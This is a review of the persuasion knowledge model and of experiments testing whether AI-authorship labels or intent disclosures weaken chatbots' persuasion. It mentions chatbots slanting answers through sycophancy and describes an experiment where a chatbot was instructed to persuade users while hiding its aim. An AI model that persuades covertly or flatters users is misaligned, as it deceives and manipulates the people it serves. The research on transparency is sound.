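# Persuasion Knowledge, AI Authorship Labels and Users' Resistance to Influence by AI

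## The persuasion knowledge model

Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows or believes about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to respond to them. Most adults have a good deal of it. They know that a shop prints "limited time offer" on a poster to hurry them, and that a salesperson may compliment them to sell a jacket. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term in 1994 and proposed the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how people use this knowledge. Researchers in marketing, advertising and psychology have since used the model to study how people deal with advertisements and salespeople.

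People ask chatbots for facts, advice, recommendations and comfort, and the answers can change what they think or buy. The company behind a chatbot can instruct it to argue for a position or favor a product. A chatbot can also slant its answers without such instructions, for example by agreeing too readily with the user. An obvious remedy is to tell users about these influences, on the assumption that people can guard against an influence they know about. The persuasion knowledge model, the usual starting point for judging that assumption, only partly supports it.

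### Targets, agents and what they know

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. Researchers had mostly taken the persuader's side and studied what makes a message work. Their model has two parties, each with goals. The persuasion agent is whoever the target holds responsible for an influence attempt, and may want a sale, a vote or a change of mind. The target may want a good laptop, a correct opinion, a pleasant afternoon or just an end to the conversation.

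The target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge concerns the thing under discussion, such as laptops. Agent knowledge concerns the particular persuader, including how competent, honest and pushy they are. Persuasion knowledge concerns persuasion itself. The agent has a matching set, with knowledge of the target in place of knowledge of the agent. Each kind of knowledge can partly make up for a lack of another. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people with little topic knowledge, say about a new kind of product, rely more on their persuasion knowledge. The model applies even when these beliefs are false. A shopper who wrongly thinks that a salesperson works on commission will still act on that belief.

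Suppose a student goes into an electronics shop for a laptop under $800. He knows roughly how much memory he needs and has heard that the chain's staff understand computers. A salesperson asks where he studies and says that her brother went there. He likes her for it, and they chat. Then she shows him a $1,000 laptop. He says he will think about it and walks to a second shop, where another salesperson asks the same question and also says that a brother went there.

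The student now hears the remark as a sales tactic, because he has worked out that pointing to something in common is a way of selling. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, in which a person begins to see something that an agent does as a tactic and responds to it as one from then on. The change can also make the student reconsider the first salesperson, whom he had liked. His new interpretation can be mistaken, since the second salesperson may really have a brother. A change of meaning can come from instruction as well as experience. For example, asking people whether they intend to do something makes them somewhat more likely to do it, although the question seems innocent. This effect shrank when researchers taught participants about it.

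The model calls what the student does next coping, which means managing the encounter so as to reach his own goals. He could walk out. He could also stay, ignore the brother, test the salesperson's expertise with a question he already knows the answer to, and buy the $1,000 machine because it suits him. Both responses count as coping, since accepting the message is sometimes the best way to reach one's goals. Researchers who interviewed shoppers and ran experiments with them later counted fifteen coping strategies. Some were defensive, such as reading up beforehand or bringing a friend along. In others, shoppers tried to make use of the salesperson by explaining what they needed or accepting help. A warning in advance can strengthen resistance, as can the irritation at being pushed that psychologists call reactance. But contrary to what many readers of the theory assume, the model does not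 predict that a person who spots a tactic will automatically resist it.

### When people use what they know

People do not always use the persuasion knowledge they have. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that shoppers use it when they infer that a salesperson's behavior may have a persuasion motive. They are more likely to infer this when the motive is accessible, meaning that it comes to mind easily, as it does on a used-car lot, and when they have spare mental capacity, because the inference takes effort. Shoppers first take the behavior at face value and might think the salesperson is nice. They correct that impression in light of what the salesperson stands to gain only if they have attention left over.

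One of their experiments varied both conditions. A salesperson flattered a shopper either before the purchase, when the motive is plain, or after it, when the compliment has no obvious use. Some participants were in the shopper's position and had a conversation and a purchase to manage, while others only observed and so had more attention to spare. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, flattery before the purchase led both shoppers and observers to see the salesperson as less sincere. When the flattery came after the purchase, observers were still suspicious, but shoppers were more inclined to believe the compliment was sincere. The number of participants' suspicious thoughts accounted for this pattern.

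Campbell and Kirmani also found that busy shoppers became suspicious if material unrelated to the sale had first brought persuasion motives to mind. Reminding them of persuasion tactics in general did not work. A warning that manipulative techniques exist may therefore do little for a busy person unless it explains why somebody would use them in that situation. A person halfway through a task with an AI assistant seems to be in much the same position as the shopper who has just paid, with little attention to spare and no obvious sign of a persuasion motive.

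Shoppers can be too suspicious of salespeople as well as too trusting. In the doctoral thesis *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main gave participants written scenarios and found that those flattered before a purchase adjusted accurately for the salesperson's ulterior motive. Those flattered afterward reacted more negatively than the situation warranted, which Main calls the sinister attribution error. Florida State University (2007) describes related fieldwork at a sunglasses kiosk, where clerks flattered some of 102 customers before they bought, others afterward, and only chatted with the rest. The researchers wanted to know whether distrust of a salesperson comes from deliberation or arises automatically. If part of it is automatic, Campbell and Kirmani's account, in which suspicion takes effort, is incomplete.

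The two lines of work can be reconciled because they use different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared shoppers with onlookers, whereas Main compared shoppers' reactions with what the facts justified. A shopper can be less suspicious than an onlooker but still more suspicious than the facts justify.

Some people also look for a motive more readily than others. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, compared prevention-focused people, who want to avoid losses, with promotion-focused people, who want to make gains. Prevention-focused people judged brands more harshly when there was only a hint of manipulative intent, but the two groups judged brands alike when the intent was glaring or when nothing hinted at it. When Kirmani and Zhu prompted suspicion themselves, promotion-focused people reacted much as prevention-focused people did.

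### Suspicion and trust

In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) note that most results show that people who use their persuasion knowledge cope more and evaluate what marketers do less favorably. They add that the findings vary considerably.

Some persuasion tactics deserve trust. A generous warranty is a sales tactic, but a shopper who recognizes it as one may also realize that a maker of bad washing machines could not afford to offer it. Across four studies in *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that when an agent uses a credible tactic, thinking about persuasion can lead people to evaluate the agent and the offer more favorably. They regard this as consistent with the 1994 model, and it is, because knowing how persuasion works includes knowing which tactics are honest.

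Another difficulty is that researchers have often used material about deceptive advertising to get participants to think about persuasion. *Priming Skepticism*, a later article on the same theme, objects that such one-sided prompts make people skeptical and so cannot show what persuasion knowledge does by itself. This objection is a reason to read the average result in the literature with some caution, since participants' distrust after a reminder of dishonest salespeople shows little about how they would have reacted without it. The same concern applies to experiments with AI in which the warning both informs people and tells them to be on guard.

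In the most recent review, *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) consider the field's work on effects relevant to traditional media advertising a major strength, but they think it lacks theory to explain those effects. They suggest borrowing from dual-process theories, which separate quick, automatic judgment from slow, effortful judgment. They also want researchers to study content marketing, in which a company publishes material that people might want to read or watch for its own sake. An hour-long conversation with an AI assistant that the user sought out is even less like a television commercial. The persuasion knowledge model may well apply to such conversations, but the evidence for it comes largely from advertising and in-store selling.

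### Measuring persuasion knowledge

Researchers measure persuasion knowledge mostly with self-report questionnaires. Some researchers treat it as a lasting trait and ask respondents, for example, whether they can see through sales gimmicks or tell when an offer has strings attached. The answers reflect confidence as much as knowledge. Others ask participants about a single advertisement or conversation afterward, having them rate how hard the source was trying to persuade them, or how sincere or manipulative it seemed. Studies are hard to compare because there is no standard measure.

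The term also covers several different things. One set of scales, for brands that pay to appear in television programs, blogs and video games, has nine components. They include recognizing the paid content, knowing who pays for it, understanding the tactics, and thinking the practice dishonest or inappropriate. In the developers' survey of 614 people, the knowledge components did not form a single measure, so a person could do well on one and badly on another. On average, 82 percent of respondents recognized a prominent placement and 62 percent a subtle one. Understanding how paid placement works had little to do with whether respondents said they avoided advertising. Disapproval predicted avoidance better, though still modestly, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

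Suppose participants talk to a chatbot about immigration and afterward give it a high score for trying to persuade them. The score shows at most that they recognized an influence attempt, not that they resisted it. Even recognition during the conversation is uncertain, because asking whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them brings a persuasion motive to mind, perhaps for the first time, when the conversation has already had its effect. Cause and effect may also run in the opposite direction from the one that interests the researcher, since someone who disliked the chatbot's conclusion from the start may decide for that reason that it was pushing an agenda.

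People can also think worse of an agent and still comply. *Sales and sincerity* (2008) reports experiments on recommendations from an acquaintance with a financial stake in them. When the researchers brought to mind the norms of friendship rather than those of buying and selling, participants rated the recommender as less sincere but were more willing to accept the offer. A researcher who looked only at the sincerity ratings would have wrongly concluded that the friendship setting protected people. In a second study, disclosing the financial motive improved people's opinion of the recommender, but only when they could give the interaction their full attention.

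Flattery shows a similar gap. In experiments summarized by HKUST (2010), a university in Hong Kong, participants read a leaflet in which a clothing store paid them insincere compliments. Of those who chose a coupon immediately afterward, 54 percent took the flattering store's, compared with 80 percent of those who chose after a delay. The researchers distinguish explicit attitudes, which people report on reflection, from implicit ones, which are automatic and may go unreported. When participants later read bad things about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, only their explicit attitudes became less favorable. A questionnaire about the store's motives, given right after the leaflet, could easily have missed the flattery's later effect. Participants who first wrote about one of their own good qualities were less open to the flattery, which suggests that it worked partly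 by supplying something they wanted.

Discounting means adjusting one's belief to remove the effect of a source's selection or slant. It is a further step after recognition, and people may fail at it even when they try. A study of resistance therefore has to measure the attitude or choice itself, as well as what people say about the source.

### What a user can be told about an AI system

Public discussion of "transparency" about AI tends to treat several kinds of information as one. For example, when an assistant on a travel website recommends a hotel, the website could tell the user any of the following without telling them the rest.

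| What the user learns | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is | "You are chatting with an AI assistant." | Whether it has any aim beyond answering |
| Who wrote the message | "AI wrote this hotel description." | Who asked for the description, and why |
| What the system is trying to do | "This assistant has instructions to steer you toward our partner hotels." | Who gains from the booking, and how much |
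| Who benefits | "We earn a commission if you book this hotel." | Whether the commission affected the recommendation |

A statement about what a system is or who wrote a message counts as an AI label if it leaves out purpose. These are separate facts, since a human politician may post a speech that an AI system wrote, and a chatbot may pass along text that a human lawyer drafted. In the model, an AI label adds to agent knowledge but does not supply a motive. On Campbell and Kirmani's account, there is therefore no strong reason to expect it to trigger suspicion, unless the reader already associates AI with manipulation.

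An intent disclosure supplies the motive by stating what a particular system is meant to make the user think or do, and the instructions it has been given for this. Information about who benefits is less direct, because the user has to work out that a commission, for instance, might have shaped the advice, and this takes attention that a busy person lacks. A general warning, such as that AI systems can mislead or that companies can instruct them to persuade, raises the possibility of a motive without indicating whether one is present. These differences are large enough that a finding about one kind of statement should not be assumed to hold for another; for example, an intent disclosure might weaken a message even when an AI label does not.

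### Reading the experiments

Experiments on AI persuasion usually report attitude change, the difference between a person's stated position before and after a message or conversation. If a participant rates their support for a policy at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 before reading an argument for it and at 50 afterward, the attitude change is 10 points. To measure a label's effect, researchers randomly assign people to see the message with or without the label and compare the average change in the two groups.

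Since studies use different scales, researchers often convert such a difference into Cohen's d, which expresses it in units of how much people vary:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If people who see no label move 10 points on average, people who see one move 8, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect can matter a lot when millions of people read the message.

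The last tool, the equivalence test, is needed because several claims about AI labels are that the label had no effect. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, since a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference they would care about, say 3 points in either direction, and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. If the plausible range for the label's effect (conventionally the 90 percent confidence interval) runs from −1.5 to +2 points, they can conclude that the label made no difference worth caring about. If it runs from −6 to +2, the ordinary test may still find no significant difference, but the label could be reducing the message's effect by as much as 6 points.

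## Whether labeling a message as AI-written weakens it

Several governments want people to know when AI wrote what they are reading. According to *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it. Two American bills introduced in 2023 would have imposed similar requirements, but Congress did not pass them. One hope behind such rules is that readers will be harder to sway if they know a text came from AI. But labels may not have that effect, because they don't reveal a motive for readers to be suspicious of.

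### One text under three labels

The most direct test is by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, from 0 to 100. Participants then read a message in favor of the policy and rated their support again. AI wrote every message, and everyone assigned to the same policy read the same text. One group was told that an expert AI model had generated the message, another that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

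For their 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the messages, which used evidence and expert endorsements, and edited them only to correct factual errors. They chose policies on which few people have firm views, because a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message would otherwise persuade people.

The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made little difference. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw a label, 92.0 percent believed it, so disbelief does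 not explain the lack of significant effects.

The intervals show how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the message's effect by up to 1.7 points, a little under a fifth of the average shift, or increased it by as much as 2. Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. If 3 points is also the smallest difference that matters, both comparisons would pass an equivalence test. With a limit of 2 points, only the comparison with no label would pass. A message labeled as AI-written could therefore still persuade noticeably less than one labeled as written by a human expert, by up to 2.9 points, or nearly a third of the average shift.

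The comparison with no label matters most for a labeling law, since human writing would normally carry no label. It is a weaker test of how people respond to knowing that AI wrote something, because many participants assumed this even without a label. Among those who saw no label, 31 percent thought that AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

When Gallegos and colleagues left out the 86 people who did not believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10), just short of significance. The gap between the AI label and no label stayed close to zero. Older participants were an exception to the general result, responding worse to the AI label than to the human one by an estimated 3.13 points (0.46 to 5.80). The article's abstract nevertheless lists age among the characteristics that made no difference.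 It is unclear whether older people give less weight to an AI or extra weight to a human expert.

Both labels described the author as an expert, and a plain "AI-generated" label might make a message less persuasive than "expert AI model" did. The messages were also dry and factual. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that such writing persuades regardless of its author, and that a label could reduce persuasion more if the AI told personal stories or imitated a human voice. Every group read a message, so part of the 9.74 points may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. This should matter less for the comparison between labels, since all the groups had the same opportunity to guess.

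### Labels on a conversation partner

People may respond differently to a chatbot, which can answer their objections, than to a page of text. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Some of the 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI, and the others thought they were talking to an "expert."

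Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Calling the chatbot an expert made no significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favor of a model that ignores the label. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data, and the rival model here also included the chatbot's tone and several combinations of factors, so the number does not measure the evidence on the label alone.

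A bigger problem is that the "expert" label did not specify a human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21 percent suspected an AI, while the others wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, but the two groups' beliefs about their partner differed less than the labels suggest.

*Artificial Influence?*, another experiment, used clearer labels with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. One of the researchers describes it in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025). Everyone who had a conversation talked to ChatGPT, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. People became less certain of their false beliefs under every label. Those who thought they were talking to an expert changed their beliefs more,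 while the ChatGPT label made the conversation neither more nor less persuasive.

This pattern would also fit Gallegos and colleagues' data, in which the human label had a small, non-significant lead. A human expert's name may make a message more persuasive even if an AI label doesn't make it less so. If so, a labeling law would weaken AI messages falsely attributed to experts but have little effect on those with no named author.

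The clearest evidence that an AI label can reduce a chatbot's influence comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with them for three rounds. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less judged by a machine. But participants found the supposed human more neutral, and this seemed to account for much of the difference.

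Ballot and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this result. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and only about 185 people remained in each group. Those who saw through the deception may be harder to persuade in general, and the AI group was not filtered in a similar way. By a rough calculation, the human label's advantage shrinks from about 6 points to 4 if the 87 would have been persuaded as much as the AI group was, and to less than 2 if they would not have been persuaded at all.

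Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for why they found a difference when Boissin and colleagues did not. Health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, and the public may have become warier of AI between the two studies. Ballot and colleagues also disguised the AI as a human more convincingly, with a backstory, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and excluded participants who did not believe the disguise. Some combination of these factors seems likely, but the data cannot separate their effects. Even so, talking to a chatbot they knew was an AI lowered participants' confidence, while a conversation on an unrelated topic did not.

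People can also guess whether they are talking to an AI without being told. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, without saying which. Afterward, about three in four of those who had faced GPT-4 identified it correctly. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds (3 to 83 percent) of moving further toward the opponent's side than those who believed it was human.

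This is only a correlation. It may be less embarrassing to concede to a machine, or people may have inferred from strong arguments that a machine had written them. The result gives no sign that suspecting an AI protected anyone from being persuaded. The article also compared GPT-4 with and without personal information about the opponent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, later withdrew the claim that this information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. The correction does not change the result on perceived opponents.

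Older research had similar findings. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or actual behavior, though AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do.

### Where labels do lower ratings

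Many studies find a penalty for AI labels, but most measure what people think of the text or its author. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants did not simply take "AI-generated" to mean "false." The researchers trace the penalty to an assumption that AI had done the whole job.

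Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured how an AI label affected both an article's perceived accuracy and readers' support for the policy it described. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of its range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. Support for the policy was almost the same in both groups, differing by 0.02 points.

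The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but not readers' support for the policy. However, Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, and every participant read one, so the data can't show whether the article changed any minds. If it didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to weaken. The experiment is better evidence that the drop in perceived accuracy is small. The drop was even smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so part of it may be due to unfamiliarity. It was also about the same whether the article argued for the policy or gave both sides. If the label had prompted readers to look for a persuasive motive, one would expect a larger drop for the one-sided version.

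A similar split appears with advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the literature, describes an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its author as less competent. They still rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. In another experiment covered by the survey, however, people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, and this advantage disappeared when they did.

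The best-known evidence for a penalty concerns trust in people. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann found that people who admit to using AI for a task lose the trust of others, a result that held in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In one experiment, described by Glessmer (2025), students trusted a teacher who disclosed grading a test with AI less than one who mentioned a teaching assistant or said nothing. Trust fell because people believe that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the task, according to *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, from the journal that published the work (OBHDP, 2025). The loss occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

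Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that being caught hiding AI use reduces trust even more than disclosing it, as the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* points out. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM or Human?* that the penalty was smaller among people with a favorable view of AI.

In the persuasion knowledge model's terms, these experiments are about the agent, meaning whoever is trying to persuade. They show that a politician who admits to having a chatbot draft a speech may seem less trustworthy, which could matter for the next election, but not that the speech persuades fewer people. They show even less about a chatbot that speaks on its own behalf, because no person seems to have avoided the work of writing.

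The largest collection of evidence on how people respond to AI is *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, 2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with about 76,000 participants. On average, people responded somewhat less favorably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). The average was −0.12 for research from 2020 onward, and 0.02, or practically zero, for cognitive responses, meaning what people think of the AI rather than how they feel about it or what they do.

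The effects behind these averages vary widely. The researchers estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular label. The results also depended on which humans the AI was compared with. AI did worse than human experts (−0.27) but no worse than non-experts (0.01), which fits the idea that naming an expert has a positive effect of its own. However, most of the studies covered areas such as management, investing and health care rather than persuasion, and the most recent dates from 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots like ChatGPT.

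The meta-analysis also gives a reason not to assume that labels always affect people's opinions more than their behavior. In its recent studies, people's thoughts about AI were neutral on average, but their behavior toward it was still somewhat negative (−0.19). This does not contradict the persuasion experiments, because declining to use an AI is different from resisting its arguments.

A finding from 2026 suggests that labels could also make readers worse at telling truth from falsehood. In an experiment in China, 433 people read eight AI-written posts about science, four accurate and four misleading, in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts carried a red notice that a detector had identified the text as AI-generated. The notice made the accurate posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the misleading ones more credible. The researchers call this a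 truth-falsity crossover. They suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, and as cold, which hurts good explanations.

A simpler explanation may be that the label just made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had selected accurate posts that people found credible and misleading posts that people mostly doubted, so less confident readers would move both ratings toward the middle of the scale, producing the same result. The crossover also conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels lower the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. The Chinese participants saw labeled and unlabeled posts side by side and may think better of AI than Americans or Britons do, but nobody yet knows which difference matters. The experiment also did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's beliefs about health or food, only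 how people rated the posts themselves.

### How a rating can fall while attitudes move as before

Arithmetic partly explains the gap between what people think of a source and how far it moves them. Suppose a message moves readers by 10 points and its effect is proportional to how accurate they think it is. If a label lowers perceived accuracy from 70 to 66 on a 100-point scale, roughly the drop that Wang and colleagues found, the message will still move readers by about 9.4 points. The loss of 0.6 points is well inside the confidence intervals that Gallegos and colleagues reported. A label can therefore clearly lower ratings in one study and have no detectable effect on attitudes in another, even if it affects both.

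The effect is unlikely to be proportional, because a reader can often judge an argument without relying on its author. Someone who reads that college sports earn millions while the athletes receive no salary has a reason to support paying them, and still has that reason after learning that AI wrote the sentence. Learning this would matter more if the reader had to take the writer's word for the claim.

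This may be why labels have a clearer effect on images. According to *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photograph supports a claim because a camera recorded the scene. An AI-generated image lacks that evidence, so it is reasonable for readers to believe the claim less when they see the label. Headlines fall between written arguments and images, since they make a claim without arguing for it.

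Ratings of a message and attitudes toward its topic also measure different things. A person who doubts AI will say so when asked whether the message is accurate, because that question directs attention to the text and its source. A question about college athletes does not bring the author to mind. To correct for the author, the reader would have to remember the label, decide that AI authorship had distorted the message, and estimate by how much and in which direction. An AI label helps with none of this, but a reader who knows that an athletes' union paid for the message can at least guess which way it leans.

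The same gap appears when researchers try to lower trust in AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people that tested a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced readers' reasoning whether it was presented as the work of a human or an AI. Participants who had first received an "inoculation", a warning meant to discredit AI as a source, trusted AI-generated information less in general, but the article influenced them about as much as it did the others. Correcting the specific falsehoods reduced the article's influence, but only the correction and the warning together removed it entirely. The correction evidently helped because it identified what was wrong with the article, which the general warning did not.

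But not every study found this gap. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop in perceived accuracy, perhaps because their label called the AI an expert. Ballot and colleagues found that perceived neutrality and belief change fell together.

### Labels that make people leave

Nearly all of these experiments could miss an effect of labels because the participants had agreed to read the message or hold the conversation, usually for money, and most did so whatever the label said. Outside an experiment, people can scroll past a labeled post or end the chat, so a label could reduce AI's influence without making anyone more resistant to what they read.

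The classic example is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which predates today's chatbots. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to get a sales call from either a human or a chatbot that followed a tightly structured script. The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople and about four times as much as inexperienced ones, but purchases fell by almost 80 percent when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot.

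That is a far larger effect than any label had in the experiments on attitudes. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script. Disclosure later in the call had a smaller effect. The timing suggests that early disclosure worked largely by ending the conversation before the offer could persuade customers, and much less by helping them see through the sales pitch. People in 2019 also had little reason to expect a competent conversation from a machine, so the figure should not be applied to the present.

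Newer studies show hints of the same process. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the label made readers a little less interested in the policy. In Altay and Gilardi's, it made them less willing to share headlines, which would keep some messages from reaching other people. But an AI label does not always make people disengage. Boissin and colleagues lost more participants from the group that expected an expert (47.5 percent) than from the group that expected an AI (42.7 percent).

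Whether a label makes people leave probably depends on what they wanted from the exchange. The customers in 2019 had not asked for a call and lost nothing by hanging up. Someone who opens an AI assistant to plan a trip or understand a diagnosis already knows that it is an AI and wants its answer, so the label adds no information and gives them no reason to stop reading.

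## Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them

Unlike an AI label, an intent disclosure states the chatbot's motive. Users don't have to infer it from how the chatbot talks, so they may resist even when they are busy. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such a disclosure can cut a chatbot's influence roughly in half, although a vaguer warning may work about as well.

### Why a warning might help

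Psychologists call advance notice of a persuasion attempt forewarning. One explanation of its effect is that it gives people a reason to argue back. Someone who hears that a speaker will call for higher bus fares can think of objections before the speech and look for weak points during it. In 1977 Petty and Cacioppo warned participants about a message they would disagree with and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, calculated that these participants ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from the message's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

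The usual effect is smaller. Wood and Quinn pooled 17 comparisons between people who were warned before receiving a message and people who were not. Warned people moved less toward the message (d = −0.38, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.28). Six experiments varied the personal stakes, for instance by telling students that a new exam requirement would begin either at once or years later. Across these experiments, the warning had a large effect when the stakes were high (−0.92) and none when they were low (−0.01). It also had no significant effect when an unrelated task distracted people between the warning and the message. Resistance therefore seems to take thought, which fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy shoppers are slow to suspect a salesperson.

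Warnings also affect people's views before the message arrives. People who expect to hear an argument on a topic they don't care much about shift toward its position (d = 0.37), especially if the speaker is an expert. The shift mostly disappears if the researchers then cancel the message. Wood and Quinn think that people are protecting their self-image, since agreeing in advance lets them avoid being talked into it.

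The other main explanation is reactance, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, the theory assumes that people want autonomy and feel driven to restore it when something threatens it. The threatened freedom may be to hold a certain opinion, to change it, or to commit to none. A person in this state can reject a message without thinking about its content. If reactance were the main reason why warnings work, a warning that someone intends to change people's minds should produce more resistance than one that gives only the topic and the speaker's position. Wood and Quinn found almost no difference (−0.45 and −0.42). This is only weak evidence against reactance, because the comparison rests on 12 studies and few of them measured what participants felt.

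Warnings also left some of the influence intact. In seven studies that allowed the comparison, people who received both a warning and a message still ended up slightly closer to the message's position than people who received neither (d = 0.21). However, a more cautious calculation that allows for differences between the studies was also consistent with no effect. All of these studies date from before 2000, and the messages were mostly written texts or recordings, which, unlike a chatbot, could not respond to objections.

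### The same chatbot with and without a stated purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with an intent disclosure in live conversations. In late July 2026, they asked 1,500 British adults three questions about their views on one of 60 policies and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted for two to six rounds with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and answered the questions again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

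The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the information around it varied. One group saw no disclosure. Before the chat, a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. A third group saw the same card with added text, which began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and gave the position the chatbot would argue for. The added text also quoted the main part of the chatbot's instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions and had been told not to mention its aim. Both disclosure groups also saw a banner throughout the chat, which for the third group repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

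Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure, 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who learned the chatbot's purpose. After adjustment for participants' starting views, disclosing the intent reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (4.4 to 9.3). This is a small effect by convention (d = 0.25) because attitudes varied widely between people, but it is about half of the chatbot's influence.

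The label itself made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. Their estimate was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the effect passed the equivalence test and would have passed even with a limit of 2.1 points. This is firmer evidence than Gallegos and colleagues' similar result with written messages. In the group that saw only the label, 97.8 percent remembered it afterward, so the result wasn't due to people overlooking it.

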